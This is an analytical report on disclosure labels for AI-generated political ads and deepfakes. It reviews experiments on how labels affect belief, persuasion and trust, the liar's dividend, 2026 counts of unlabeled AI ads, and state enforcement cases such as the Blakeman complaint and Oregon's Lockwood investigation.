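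The comparison is rough because the experiments used still images, and the Colorado figure comes from the second experiment while the others come from the first. It still suggests that the wording in New York's and Colorado's laws reduces false belief more than the two-word notice the NRSC chose.

The same evidence supports the objection that such wording is not neutral, because people reacted to it more strongly than to a plain statement about AI. A state has a reason to choose the stronger wording if it wants a label to correct false beliefs, and the plain statement if it wants the label to resemble a campaign-finance notice.

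The stronger wording would also make an ad with a synthetic narrator and true claims seem deceptive, so it suits a law limited to materially deceptive media better than one that covers every use of AI.

### Why labels leave so much influence in place

One explanation is that readers learn from an AI label how content was made, but not whether it is false. A reader who learns that AI wrote a sound policy argument, such as a case for paying student athletes, has no strong reason to reject it. In the chatbot experiment, the label also added almost no information, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

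That cannot be the whole explanation, because the label on the written messages changed what people believed about the author without changing how persuasive the messages were. Gallegos and colleagues, who had corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, suggest that the messages persuaded through facts and logic, which work much the same regardless of the author. If so, their result applies less to an emotional ad, and very little to a fabricated quotation, which persuades only because people believe a particular person said it.

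People also infer more from a label than it states. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers doubted labeled headlines even when the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. Inferring "false" from "AI-generated" happened to be correct for the images that Wittenberg and colleagues used, but it would be only half right for the Talarico video, because the posts were real and the asides were not.

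Another possible explanation is that people remember the image but forget the warning, and in time take the fake for a real event. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) tested whether people forget the warning in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*. In their study, 204 people, mostly in their early twenties, watched about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each captioned "actual video" or "Deepfake". Later in the same session, they correctly recalled 93.8 percent of the deepfakes and 84.2 percent of the genuine clips. Forgetting therefore does not seem to explain why warned viewers are still influenced minutes later. It might matter over the weeks between an ad and an election, which these experiments did not cover.

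Clark and Lewandowsky's participants remembered the warning, and many believed it. Spearing and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the fake still influenced them. They suggest that people try to build a complete story of an event, with a cause and a culprit. If a warning removes the only culprit they have heard of, they keep using the fake to fill the gap. If so, a label would work better if it also gave the true story, such as what the candidate really said. Neither New York's nor Colorado's required wording includes that.

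Viewers also rely more on what they see in a video than on a label. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the 50 people who saw the warning and the deepfake concluded that the video was fake, but only 6 of the 30 mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual flaw. As fakes lose their flaws, viewers will have to rely more on labels to recognize them.

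### From a survey to a 30-second ad

Labels were easier to notice in these experiments than they are in a campaign. The warnings before the deepfake videos appeared on their own, and in Spearing and colleagues' study they stayed up for at least five seconds. The NRSC's notice, by contrast, was small and faint for most of the Talarico video. Even with a single post on the screen, some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they had missed the label at first, and more people would miss it in a feed.

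Experiments also exaggerate how much persuasion a label could prevent. Gallegos and colleagues picked policies that people had not thought much about, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked policies on which an earlier study had found large effects. Voters in a Senate race have usually already chosen a party, so they are harder to persuade.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment that measured persuasion beyond a single survey session. The researchers invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. They paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on the study's platform. After eight weeks of covert AI persuasion, participants' political views had hardly changed. People who agree to such a study are not typical voters, and these participants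 were somewhat more Democratic and more politically engaged than the voters invited. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 12.6 points from one short chat as the effect of a campaign.

A label on an ad might therefore reduce persuasion less than in the laboratory, because the ad persuades less. A label on a deepfake might reduce it more, because participants in the chatbot experiment learned nothing from the label, while someone who sees a convincing fake of a governor in a feed may not know it is synthetic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results do not settle whether labels are useful in such cases.

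The biggest gap in the research is how labels affect vote intention. The experiments on arguments measured support for policies, and those on fabricated events measured belief, guilt or willingness to share. Two studies used campaign ads. One, which its author described in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), showed people ads for invented candidates, and the other appears in Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Both mainly examine how the label affects trust in the sponsor. Nobody appears to have shown that a label on a deepfake of a real candidate changes how people vote.

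### Recordings and phone calls

Research on labeled audio is even scarcer. Audio has no visual flaws, such as blurred hands or odd shadows, to reveal a fake, and people who are not listening for fakes do little better than chance at telling synthetic speech from real speech. A spoken notice could therefore be more informative to listeners than a written one is to viewers of a clumsy video. But no published experiment seems to have compared voters' responses to a cloned political voice with and without such a notice.

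The closest studies compared formats of political fakes but did not test labels. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a blog report, describes a fall 2020 experiment that put fake stories about Elizabeth Warren into a news feed. Audio deceived 44 percent of people, and video and text each deceived 42 percent. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a study that compared homemade political fakes in audio, video and text, measuring false memories, opinions and voting intentions. Together, the studies suggest that a fake voice is about as deceptive as a fake video, though the 2020 voices were much cruder than today's.

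*Digital Lyrebirds* combined cloned voices with disclosure, but it studied trust in a partner in an investment game. The researchers varied whether participants knew that their partner was a chatbot and whether it spoke in a clone of the participant's voice. Participants trusted the chatbot significantly more when it sounded like them. The game had no candidate, false quotation or vote, so it provides little evidence about robocalls.

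Any prediction for phone calls is therefore an extrapolation. A recorded message that opens with "this is an AI imitation of the governor's voice" resembles Clark and Lewandowsky's setup, in which the warning came first and concerned the specific item. By analogy, the notice might remove much, but not all, of the message's effect. A notice at the end would probably do less, if only because many people would already have hung up.

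Research on chatbots is a better guide to AI agents that answer a voter's questions. Conversations seem to persuade people about as much whether they think they are talking to a human or an AI. A notice that the voice is synthetic might therefore do little to make the agent's arguments less persuasive. It could still stop the listener from believing that the opposing candidate had personally promised to close the state's rural hospitals.

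### The case for a label that only informs

A label can be worth having even if it changes nobody's opinion. Few people would repeal the rule that political ads disclose who paid for them just because the disclosure didn't make the ads less convincing. Voters have a similar interest in knowing whether a candidate really said the words they hear.

Labels do reasonably well at informing viewers about synthetic media. Participants in Tenhundfeld and colleagues' experiment could later tell most of the fake statements from the real ones. However, the experiment had no unlabeled group, and it also labeled the genuine clips, which state election laws do not require. In Wittenberg and colleagues' study, participants rated the AI label 0.65 standard deviations more helpful than the "Misleading" label for understanding how an image was made.

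Labels do not convince everyone who sees them. Depending on the experiment, between 18 and 40 percent of Clark and Lewandowsky's participants who saw the specific warning before the deepfake did not conclude that the video was fake. Some of them may have suspected a trick by the researchers, but voters also have reasons to distrust a label, especially one that discredits an attack on a candidate they dislike.

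The distinction also affects how a state should defend its rule. If the state tells a court that labels protect voters from persuasion, the evidence is weak and the aim itself is suspect, because the First Amendment gives governments little room to make political arguments less convincing. If it says that labels reduce mistaken beliefs about what a candidate said or did, the experiments on images and videos offer modest support. The weak effect of labels on arguments then helps the state's case, because a campaign that uses a synthetic narrator to make an honest case would lose little persuasive power, though it might lose some of the audience's trust. A campaign that fabricates a confession would lose much of the fabrication's intended effect.

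## How labels change trust in candidates and in genuine media

A label can change whom and what people trust even if it barely changes their opinions. Viewers may think less of the candidate who ran the ad. They may also trust unlabeled clips more, including some that are fake. As people hear more about fakes, politicians may find it easier to dismiss real recordings as fake.

### What a label costs the sponsor

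*In Disclaimers We Trust* (2024), a study from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, tested labels on campaign ads. Scott Brennen, who led the research, told Marketplace that participants watched two ads for invented county commission candidates, set in real districts. Some candidates seemed to be Republicans, some Democrats, and some had no clear party. More than 1,000 people took part, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*.

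Each ad carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or none. Michigan's label says the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Florida's says generative AI made all or part of the video. Michigan requires its label only on deceptive material, while Florida requires one on any political ad that uses AI.

The labels hurt candidates who used AI, whether the use was deceptive or fairly harmless. The effects were small, which Brennen attributed partly to viewers who never noticed the label. In attack ads without a label, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label significantly lowered the attacker's ratings but left the target's unchanged, so there is no sign that it repaired any damage to the target.

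Participants gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and candidates with no party, but not to those of the opposing party. Brennen thinks the opposing candidates' ratings were already too low to fall much further. Lower ratings among supporters could still matter, because campaign ads do more to raise money and turn out supporters than to convert opponents.

Participants thought of AI only when the label mentioned it. Those who saw Michigan's label, which does not mention AI, generally guessed that the makers had used something like video editing, as did those who saw no label. New York's required sentence does not mention AI either.

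The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) reported a similar penalty in 2026. Its foundation made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral candidate, one with no AI content and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval dropped sharply when the label "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" appeared, even on the version made without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections. Viewers also paid closer attention at that moment. Many missed the label in small type, while larger type measurably reduced trust.

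AAPC's members make political ads and have an interest in fewer label rules, so the finding deserves some caution. But in the version without AI, viewers were reacting to the notice itself, not to any flaw in a synthetic face. If that holds outside the experiment, a campaign could gain by getting a label attached to a rival's genuine ad, the kind of manipulation critics of the FCC's broadcast proposal predicted.

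In commercial advertising, by contrast, a study of 900 US respondents, reported in TV Technology's *Study*, tested four ways of labeling AI video ads and found no decline in any measure of performance. The researchers limited this conclusion to well-made ads. Choosing a candidate also differs from buying a product because honesty is part of what a candidate offers, so the political experiments are the better guide here.

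### Who would choose to label

Research on workplaces suggests that the penalty also exists outside politics. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People who disclosed using AI earned less trust than people who did not. The penalty was smaller among evaluators who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

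These experiments concern work and organizations, not candidates. Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to people expecting human effort in writing and thinking, and seeing work as less legitimate when AI replaces that effort. Voters may not hold campaign ads to the same standard, since they know that consultants write and produce most of them.

According to the abstract of the paper *The transparency dilemma*, disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a sponsor can't expect voters to forgive a label just because the law required it. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

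A sponsor deciding whether to label an ad therefore has to compare a small, certain loss of support with a larger, uncertain one. Suppose a label lowers a campaign's support by one point, and exposure of unlabeled AI use before the vote lowers it by three. If the use of AI is harmless and hiding it gains the campaign nothing, labeling is the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds one in three.

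Now suppose that the ad is a fabricated confession. Without a label, it gains the campaign three points if nobody exposes it in time and loses three if somebody does. A label would wipe out the gain. Labeling is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure exceeds two in three. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The more a sponsor gains from deceiving people, the more certain it must be of getting caught before it will label an ad voluntarily.

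Releasing a fake in the last days of a campaign lowers the risk further, because exposure after election day can't lose the candidate votes. A candidate can also leave the attack to an outside group. The New York University experiment measured the damage to a candidate's own ratings, and an outside group isn't on the ballot, so it has no such ratings to damage.

Ordinary creators seem to make a similar calculation. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) interviewed a producer of finance content who had used AI to extend magazine images without disclosing it. The producer considered the edits minor and worried that viewers would assume AI had made all of a labeled post and scroll past it. This is one person's account, but it shows how creators can hide their use of AI without intending to deceive.

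In *Deepfakes in Elections*, a briefing for Vermont legislators, Underhill and Kuckuk warned that a label "may hurt the campaign that uses it". Vermont still adopted a deepfake law the following year. This risk is a strong reason not to rely on voluntary labels, but it is not necessarily a reason against such a law, since a legislature might welcome anything that makes AI attack ads less attractive. Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with a mandatory rule if it is strictly enforced.

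### What a missing label seems to mean

If the sponsors with the most to hide are the least likely to label, many of the worst fakes will circulate unlabeled. Viewers may then think they are genuine because other media carry labels. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic political clips, 100 of them fake, and viewers can't tell which from the picture or sound. Without labels, each clip has a 90 percent chance of being genuine. Then the platform labels 33 of the fakes, about the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found labeled in their sample of actual posts. Of the 967 clips without a label, 900 are genuine, or 93 percent, so a viewer is right to trust unlabeled clips slightly more than before.

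Labeling causes problems when viewers overestimate how many fakes the platform catches. A viewer who believes that it catches 90 of the 100 fakes will think that 900 of the 910 unlabeled clips, or 99 percent, are genuine. That viewer expects one unlabeled clip in 91 to be fake, when the real figure is about one in 14, and so will trust the 67 fakes that the platform missed more than they should.

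In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for the effect in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed genuine news photographs, and six showed images that AI had generated or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images carried a label, headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then said whether they believed each event had happened.

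Both labels reduced belief in the images that carried them by a little under 0.3 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between the wordings. Among participants who had seen labels, belief in unlabeled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth the size of that drop. The rise was probably real, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.014 to 0.100.

On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the genuine photographs rose by 0.024, a statistically significant gain. Belief in the unlabeled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra confidence therefore seems to have gone to the genuine photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues call this evidence weak because the experiment was too small to compare the two kinds of image reliably.

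These results allow a rough estimate for the feed of 1,000 clips. It assumes that belief falls by 0.09 for each labeled fake and rises by 0.019, the average for all unlabeled images, for each unlabeled fake. The 33 labeled fakes then lose about 3.0 points of belief in total and the 67 unlabeled fakes gain about 1.3, so labeling still reduces belief in fakes overall. The two effects would cancel out if the platform labeled about 17 percent of the fakes, and below that share labels would increase belief in fakes overall.

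That threshold is only a guide. Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled half of the AI images, and the effect on unlabeled images may change when labels are rarer. The estimate also weights all fakes equally. A sponsor who strips the metadata from a fabricated confession is probably spreading a more damaging fake than the average user who leaves the metadata in, so the unlabeled fakes that gain credibility could matter more than the labeled ones that lose it.

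A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, supports the basic finding. In its two experiments, 11,044 people evaluated political news posts, and labeling only some of the AI images made the unlabeled content seem more authentic.

The effect has a precedent in fact-checking. Research from 2020 that Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss found that warnings on some false headlines reduced belief in those headlines but slightly raised belief in headlines without warnings, by about a third as much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rise persisted even when the researchers explained the labeling policy to participants. A notice saying "we cannot label everything" may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

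In the 2020 research, a "Verified" label on items that fact-checkers had confirmed removed the effect, because a missing warning no longer looked like approval. Similarly, a broadcaster or campaign could mark its footage as authentic when it films an event. Most ordinary clips would carry neither a warning nor an authenticity mark, so viewers would have to learn that these clips are unchecked.

### General warnings about deepfakes

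Labels on individual items seem to make people trust unlabeled genuine footage a little more. A general warning to watch out for deepfakes may have the opposite effect, because it gives people a reason to doubt everything.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested general warnings about deepfakes in two online experiments on political videos. The warnings did not make participants better at spotting manipulated videos, but led them to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, cite other research in which awareness of misinformation lowered the credibility of accurate information.

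Judges in California and Hawaii named public education as a way to fight deepfakes without restricting speech. This evidence suggests that the content of that education matters. Teaching people how to check a source might help, but a campaign that mainly tells them how convincing deepfakes have become could make them doubt a genuine recording of a candidate. Neither judge weighed that risk.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with the fictional official could have missed such a cost. A general warning lowered viewers' ratings of the official's guilt almost as much as a warning about the specific video did. The drop was desirable because the confession was fake. But no group saw a genuine confession, so the result doesn't show whether the general warning would have protected a guilty official equally well.

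### The liar's dividend

Politicians can exploit that doubt. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. In an early case, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called voice recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were real.

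The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about one of four real scandals in which a former politician had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks, either by watching the video or by reading a text version based on its transcript. They then saw either no response from the politician or a response, written by the researchers, falsely claiming that the story was misinformation.

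One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true anymore, and the other blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Both claims raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that compared text with video. In one of those experiments, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Support rose even among people from the opposing party.

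The claims failed to raise support in three of the four tests against video. The exception was the appeal to supporters in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling was stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in early 2021 to 8 percent in late 2022.

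People probably find video harder to dismiss because it looks like direct evidence. But the two denials also differed in wording, which may explain part of the gap. A politician facing a text report said only that the story was false, while one facing a video had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake. That allegation is easier to believe now than in 2022.

A newer experiment did find a benefit from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two US state legislators slurring their words. Participants heard that the legislator was allegedly drunk, then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. They rated the two legislators' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.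 Those who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

The gap of more than a point is large, but an apology is a poor baseline because it confirms that the politician did something wrong, which may itself lower ratings. Schiff and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the false claim about a video with silence. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that believing the clip was fake accounted for 0.20 of the overall 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth. Most of the benefit apparently came from something else, perhaps refusing to admit fault.

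Schiff and colleagues' results for text suggest something similar. Claiming misinformation worked better than an apology or silence, and at least as well as a simple denial, so part of the benefit politicians seem to get from the existence of fakes may come simply from denying a charge. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

Neither team tested audio-only recordings. These fall between a written report and a video, since listeners hear the candidate but can't see a face or a room. Voices are also cheap to clone, so a candidate can plausibly say "that isn't me" about a leaked phone call. The liar's dividend could well be larger for audio than for video, but this is a guess.

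Disclosure rules could increase or reduce the liar's dividend, the benefit politicians get from dismissing genuine clips as fake. If viewers expect fakes to carry labels, a clip without one may be harder to dismiss. But if a platform wrongly labels a genuine clip as AI-generated, it gives the politician an excuse to dismiss it, and viewers may be unable to spot the error. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain responses of 30 people looking at faces and found no difference between responses to AI-generated and real faces, but the responses varied with what the label said.

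### Telling discernment from blanket distrust

Some skepticism is healthy. If voters have been too quick to believe what they see, a warning that makes them doubt more is an improvement, provided that the doubt falls mainly on fakes. Researchers can check this only by showing people both genuine and fake items and measuring the gap in belief between them. They call that gap discernment. The following figures are invented:

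| Situation | Belief in genuine clips | Belief in fakes | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 percent | 50 percent | 20 points |
| Warning that improves discernment | 70 percent | 30 percent | 40 points |
| Warning that causes blanket distrust | 50 percent | 30 percent | 20 points |

If two warnings each reduce belief in fakes by 20 points, they will look equally successful in a study that shows only fakes, even if one also reduces belief in genuine media. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels only on misleading AI images. They found that labels reduced belief in those images, but they didn't measure the effect on belief in real photographs.

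By this measure, labels did well in the German experiment. Belief in labeled fakes fell and belief in genuine photographs rose, widening the gap between them by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap barely changed for unlabeled fakes. Schiff and colleagues looked at a different measure, trust in news media, and found no consistent fall after false claims of misinformation. Grohmann and colleagues found no consistent fall either, although participants who mistook a genuine clip for a deepfake tended to trust the media less.

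Labels are less helpful for judging whether a post's claim is true, because they describe where an image came from. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) paired true and false claims with both human-made and AI-generated images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more hesitant about true claims with labeled AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. That mistake would help someone who posts an old photograph of a real riot with a false date.

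*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels also reduced belief in true political posts. The Debrief describes a study of more than 400 participants in which an AI label made false science posts more credible and accurate ones less credible. Those posts differ from campaign deepfakes, but the result suggests that a label can make people worse at telling true from false, as well as fail to help them.

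When a disclosure rule covers only materially deceptive media, viewers who take "AI-generated" to mean "this didn't happen" are usually right. A rule that covers every use of AI makes a missing label more informative, but it also reduces trust in honest sponsors who use ordinary production tools.

Many voters would still choose the broader rule. The New York University researchers asked participants about labeling every use of AI in political ads, labeling only deceptive uses, and banning deceptive uses. Labeling only deceptive uses, as most states do, had the least support.

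## Enforcement as voice cloning gets cheaper

Most of the AI-made political ads that researchers found in 2026 carried no AI label. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published counts in May and September, and Greenwood (2026) reported a third, from mid-October, in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Average per ad | Ads with an AI label |
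|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $597,000 | 48 percent |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | About $490,000 | 31 percent |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million | $623,000 | 27 percent |

The newly added ads were even less likely to carry a label than the ads overall. About 51 ads had a label in the September count and about 59 in the October count, so only about eight of the 56 ads the project added in between had one, or 15 percent.

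A change in how the project found ads could explain the drop in the share of labeled ads over the summer, even if sponsors were as honest as before. In May the project relied on news reports and on searches for ads with an AI disclaimer, and its staff had only just started checking ads for signs of AI. Searching for disclaimers finds labeled ads, so the first count probably overrepresented them. As staff flagged more ads by eye, unlabeled ads would have made up more of the list.

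Unlabeled ads also had larger budgets. In September they made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. That works out to an average of about $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $345,000 per labeled one.

Republican-affiliated groups ran 90 percent of the AI ads, according to Deck. The final total for AI ads was $187 million, or 2 to 3 percent of all ad spending for the cycle. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) put that overall spending above $7 billion in late October, while the tracking firm AdImpact's estimate, which Dale Leal quotes, was above $10 billion.

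### Why a missing label is not a violation

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure. Many of the ads ran where no law applied, so this figure is not the share of sponsors who broke the law.

The ads ran in 34 states, and only 30 states require any kind of AI disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork for many of the missing labels. Even in a state with a rule, an ad may have run too early to be covered, because many of the laws apply only for 60 or 90 days before a vote (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026). For the November election, a 90-day window opened on August 5, so an ad that attacked a November opponent in May or June was usually outside it.

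Texas bans deceptive deepfake videos only in the 30 days before an election, a period that began on October 4 in 2026. By June 22, Citizens for Sanity's AI ads about James Talarico had already been shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook, according to PolitiFact. Zelly Martin, who studies communication at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would be done before the ban began.

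Many ads also fell outside the laws because they did not contain AI versions of real politicians. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that nearly half of the ads in the October count did. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Most state laws would not require a label on the rest.

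By a rough estimate, these limits could leave a few dozen clear violations, or fewer. If 73 percent of the 220 ads had no label, that is about 160 ads. If unlabeled ads were as likely as labeled ones to depict a real politician, somewhat fewer than 80 of them did. Excluding those that ran in a state without a rule, outside the window or as obvious satire would reduce the number further. Nobody appears to have published an actual count, which would require checking each ad against the law of each state where it ran.

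The Wesleyan figures cover only broadcast television, streaming television and online ads, so they also miss cloned voices in radio spots and robocalls. Synthetic voices are also hard to detect from an ad's images. Erika Franklin Fowler, one of the project's directors, said that without a disclaimer it would be hard to tell that some of the ads used AI. The true number of unlabeled ads is therefore higher than the count, by an unknown amount. The share that broke a law is lower than 73 percent.

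### New York: the Blakeman complaint

The best-known complaint of the year concerned Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. On August 10, the state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, asked the State Board of Elections to act against Blakeman's AI ads. Newsday had found at least 17 such videos posted between January 1 and July 17, many with a disclosure at the end and some with none (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). The later New York Times investigation counted at least 22 AI attack ads since April and found a disclosure on only a few.

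Several of the videos were plainly jokes, showing Governor Kathy Hochul and the New York City mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as "South Park" characters, thieves and basketball players. New York's label rule covers only realistic media and exempts satire, so a cartoon of Hochul would not need a label.

*AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes a harder case, a 43-second ad in which two people stroll through a sunny park and introduce themselves as Mamdani and Hochul. They look real, and their conversation reflects badly on them. A voiceover then presents Hochul as a "political delusion pill". Small text throughout the ad identifies Blakeman's campaign as its sponsor, but nothing mentions AI. The mock drug commercial suggests satire, but the opening could pass for a genuine campaign video, especially to a viewer who scrolled past after ten seconds.

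Blakeman's campaign called the ads clear examples of satire. The board declined to comment on the complaint in August and does not appear to have ruled on it by early December, a month after the election.

The complaint did seek a heavier penalty than a fine. Blakeman's campaign received public matching funds, and Jacobs argued that the board should not let a campaign that ignored the label rule collect them. On October 7 the party filed a second complaint asking the board to withhold further matching funds while it reviewed the campaign's contribution claims. *Democrats file complaint against Bruce Blakeman over campaign finance reports* (Hughes, 2026) quotes a campaign spokeswoman who described the second complaint as more of the same effort to cut off the money. The request was not a finding, and the state had not suspended any payments (*NY Democrats ask board to halt Blakeman campaign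 matching funds*, 2026).

New York lets depicted candidates bring a fast-track lawsuit, but Hochul does not appear to have done so. A suit would have made a judge decide whether the park video was satire in time to help voters. It would also have drawn more attention to the video, and if she had lost, Blakeman could have said that a court had approved the ads.

### Oregon and Michigan test their laws

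Oregon's disclosure law had been in force since 2024 without a test. On May 15, 2026, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate for Congress, asked the state to investigate Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican running in a different district who had posted unlabeled AI videos on Facebook. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes two of the videos. In one, Representative Janelle Bynum hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In the other, Bynum and Governor Tina Kotek menace terrified children beside a statue of a winged goat with blood pouring from its mouth.

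Lockwood denied breaking the law and told officials that it exempts satire and parody. That defense looks strong for the goat video, in which Bynum has claws and Kotek's eyes glow red. Oregon requires a notice only if a reasonable person would believe the depiction is of a real individual, and Facebook commenters quickly recognized the videos as AI. The locker-room video has fewer impossible details, though Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform and the doors swing oddly.

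Lockwood lost the primary before the investigation produced anything, and the investigation was still open in July. If investigators decide that Lockwood broke the law, they can take the case to court, where a judge could impose a fine of up to $10,000. No judge appears to have fined Lockwood by early December. The goat video alone had more than 300,000 views by July, so even the maximum fine would come to about three cents a view.

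Oregon's second investigation concerned a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission who may have used flattering AI images of herself. The same office handled this case under the same law as the attack on an opponent. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) summarizes the act as requiring candidates to disclose AI in their ads, which is broader than what the law says. A candidate who has read only such a summary may label a harmless picture, while one with a lawyer may leave a damaging video unlabeled and claim it is satire.

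In Michigan, at least one sponsor made fun of the rule while following it. A June ad by Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, shows him driving a tractor toward a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. At the end, an AI version of the state attorney general, Dana Nessel, explains that Michigan law requires the notice, then reads it out. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) quotes the wording, which closely tracks the statute. Nesbitt's campaign made the label part of the joke, although a federal judge in California had thought that a compulsory label would ruin a parody's humor.

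By mid-July, AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in Michigan, although the Republican primary for governor was full of such ads. In one ad, Perry Johnson, a 78-year-old businessman, dodges a rival's punches. A month later, Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) reported that AI-made attack ads were rampant. Complaints could be rare because most sponsors complied, most ads were too absurd to need a label, or nobody thought a complaint was worth the trouble.

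In Texas, Vikki Goodwin filed a police complaint about Dan Patrick's ads in September, before the 30-day window opened. Prosecutors would need to show that Patrick's campaign caused the videos to be published after October 4, and then overcome the parody defense. In Montana, the complaints about Dan Bartel's mailers helped Bartel win a court order against the state.

No sponsor appears to have paid a fine or been ordered to label or withdraw a 2026 ad under a state election deepfake law. That year's court orders, in Hawaii and Montana, protected sponsors.

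### What a fine costs a sponsor

A fine deters a sponsor only if the expected cost of breaking the rule exceeds what the sponsor gains by leaving off the label. Let *B* be the money behind an ad, *F* the fine and *p* the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that leaving off the label makes the ad more effective by a share *g* of its budget, so that the sponsor gains the equivalent of *g* × *B*. The fine works only if

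*p* × *F* > *g* × *B*, or *g* < *p* × *F* / *B*.

The September figures give an average *B* of about $490,000. The next table shows the largest gain that each penalty would outweigh, first if punishment is certain and then if it follows one time in four:

| Penalty | Fine on a $490,000 ad | Gain it outweighs if certain | Gain it outweighs at one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, first violation | Up to $500 | 0.1 percent | 0.03 percent |
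| Oregon | Up to $10,000 | 2 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Colorado | At least $49,000 | 10 percent | 2.5 percent |

A sponsor who expects an unlabeled ad to work 1 percent better gains the equivalent of $4,900, nearly ten times Montana's first fine, and would come out ahead even if sure of paying it. The chance of payment in 2026 seems to have been close to zero, which would make the expected cost of every fine in the table small.

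Montana's penalties for repeat offenders rise to as much as two years in prison, which a treasurer or consultant may take far more seriously than a committee takes a $500 fine. But a sponsor faces these penalties only after officials have finished with a first violation. Oregon was still investigating Lockwood eight weeks after the complaint. At that pace, a committee formed for one election could run its whole campaign before anyone counted it as a repeat offender.

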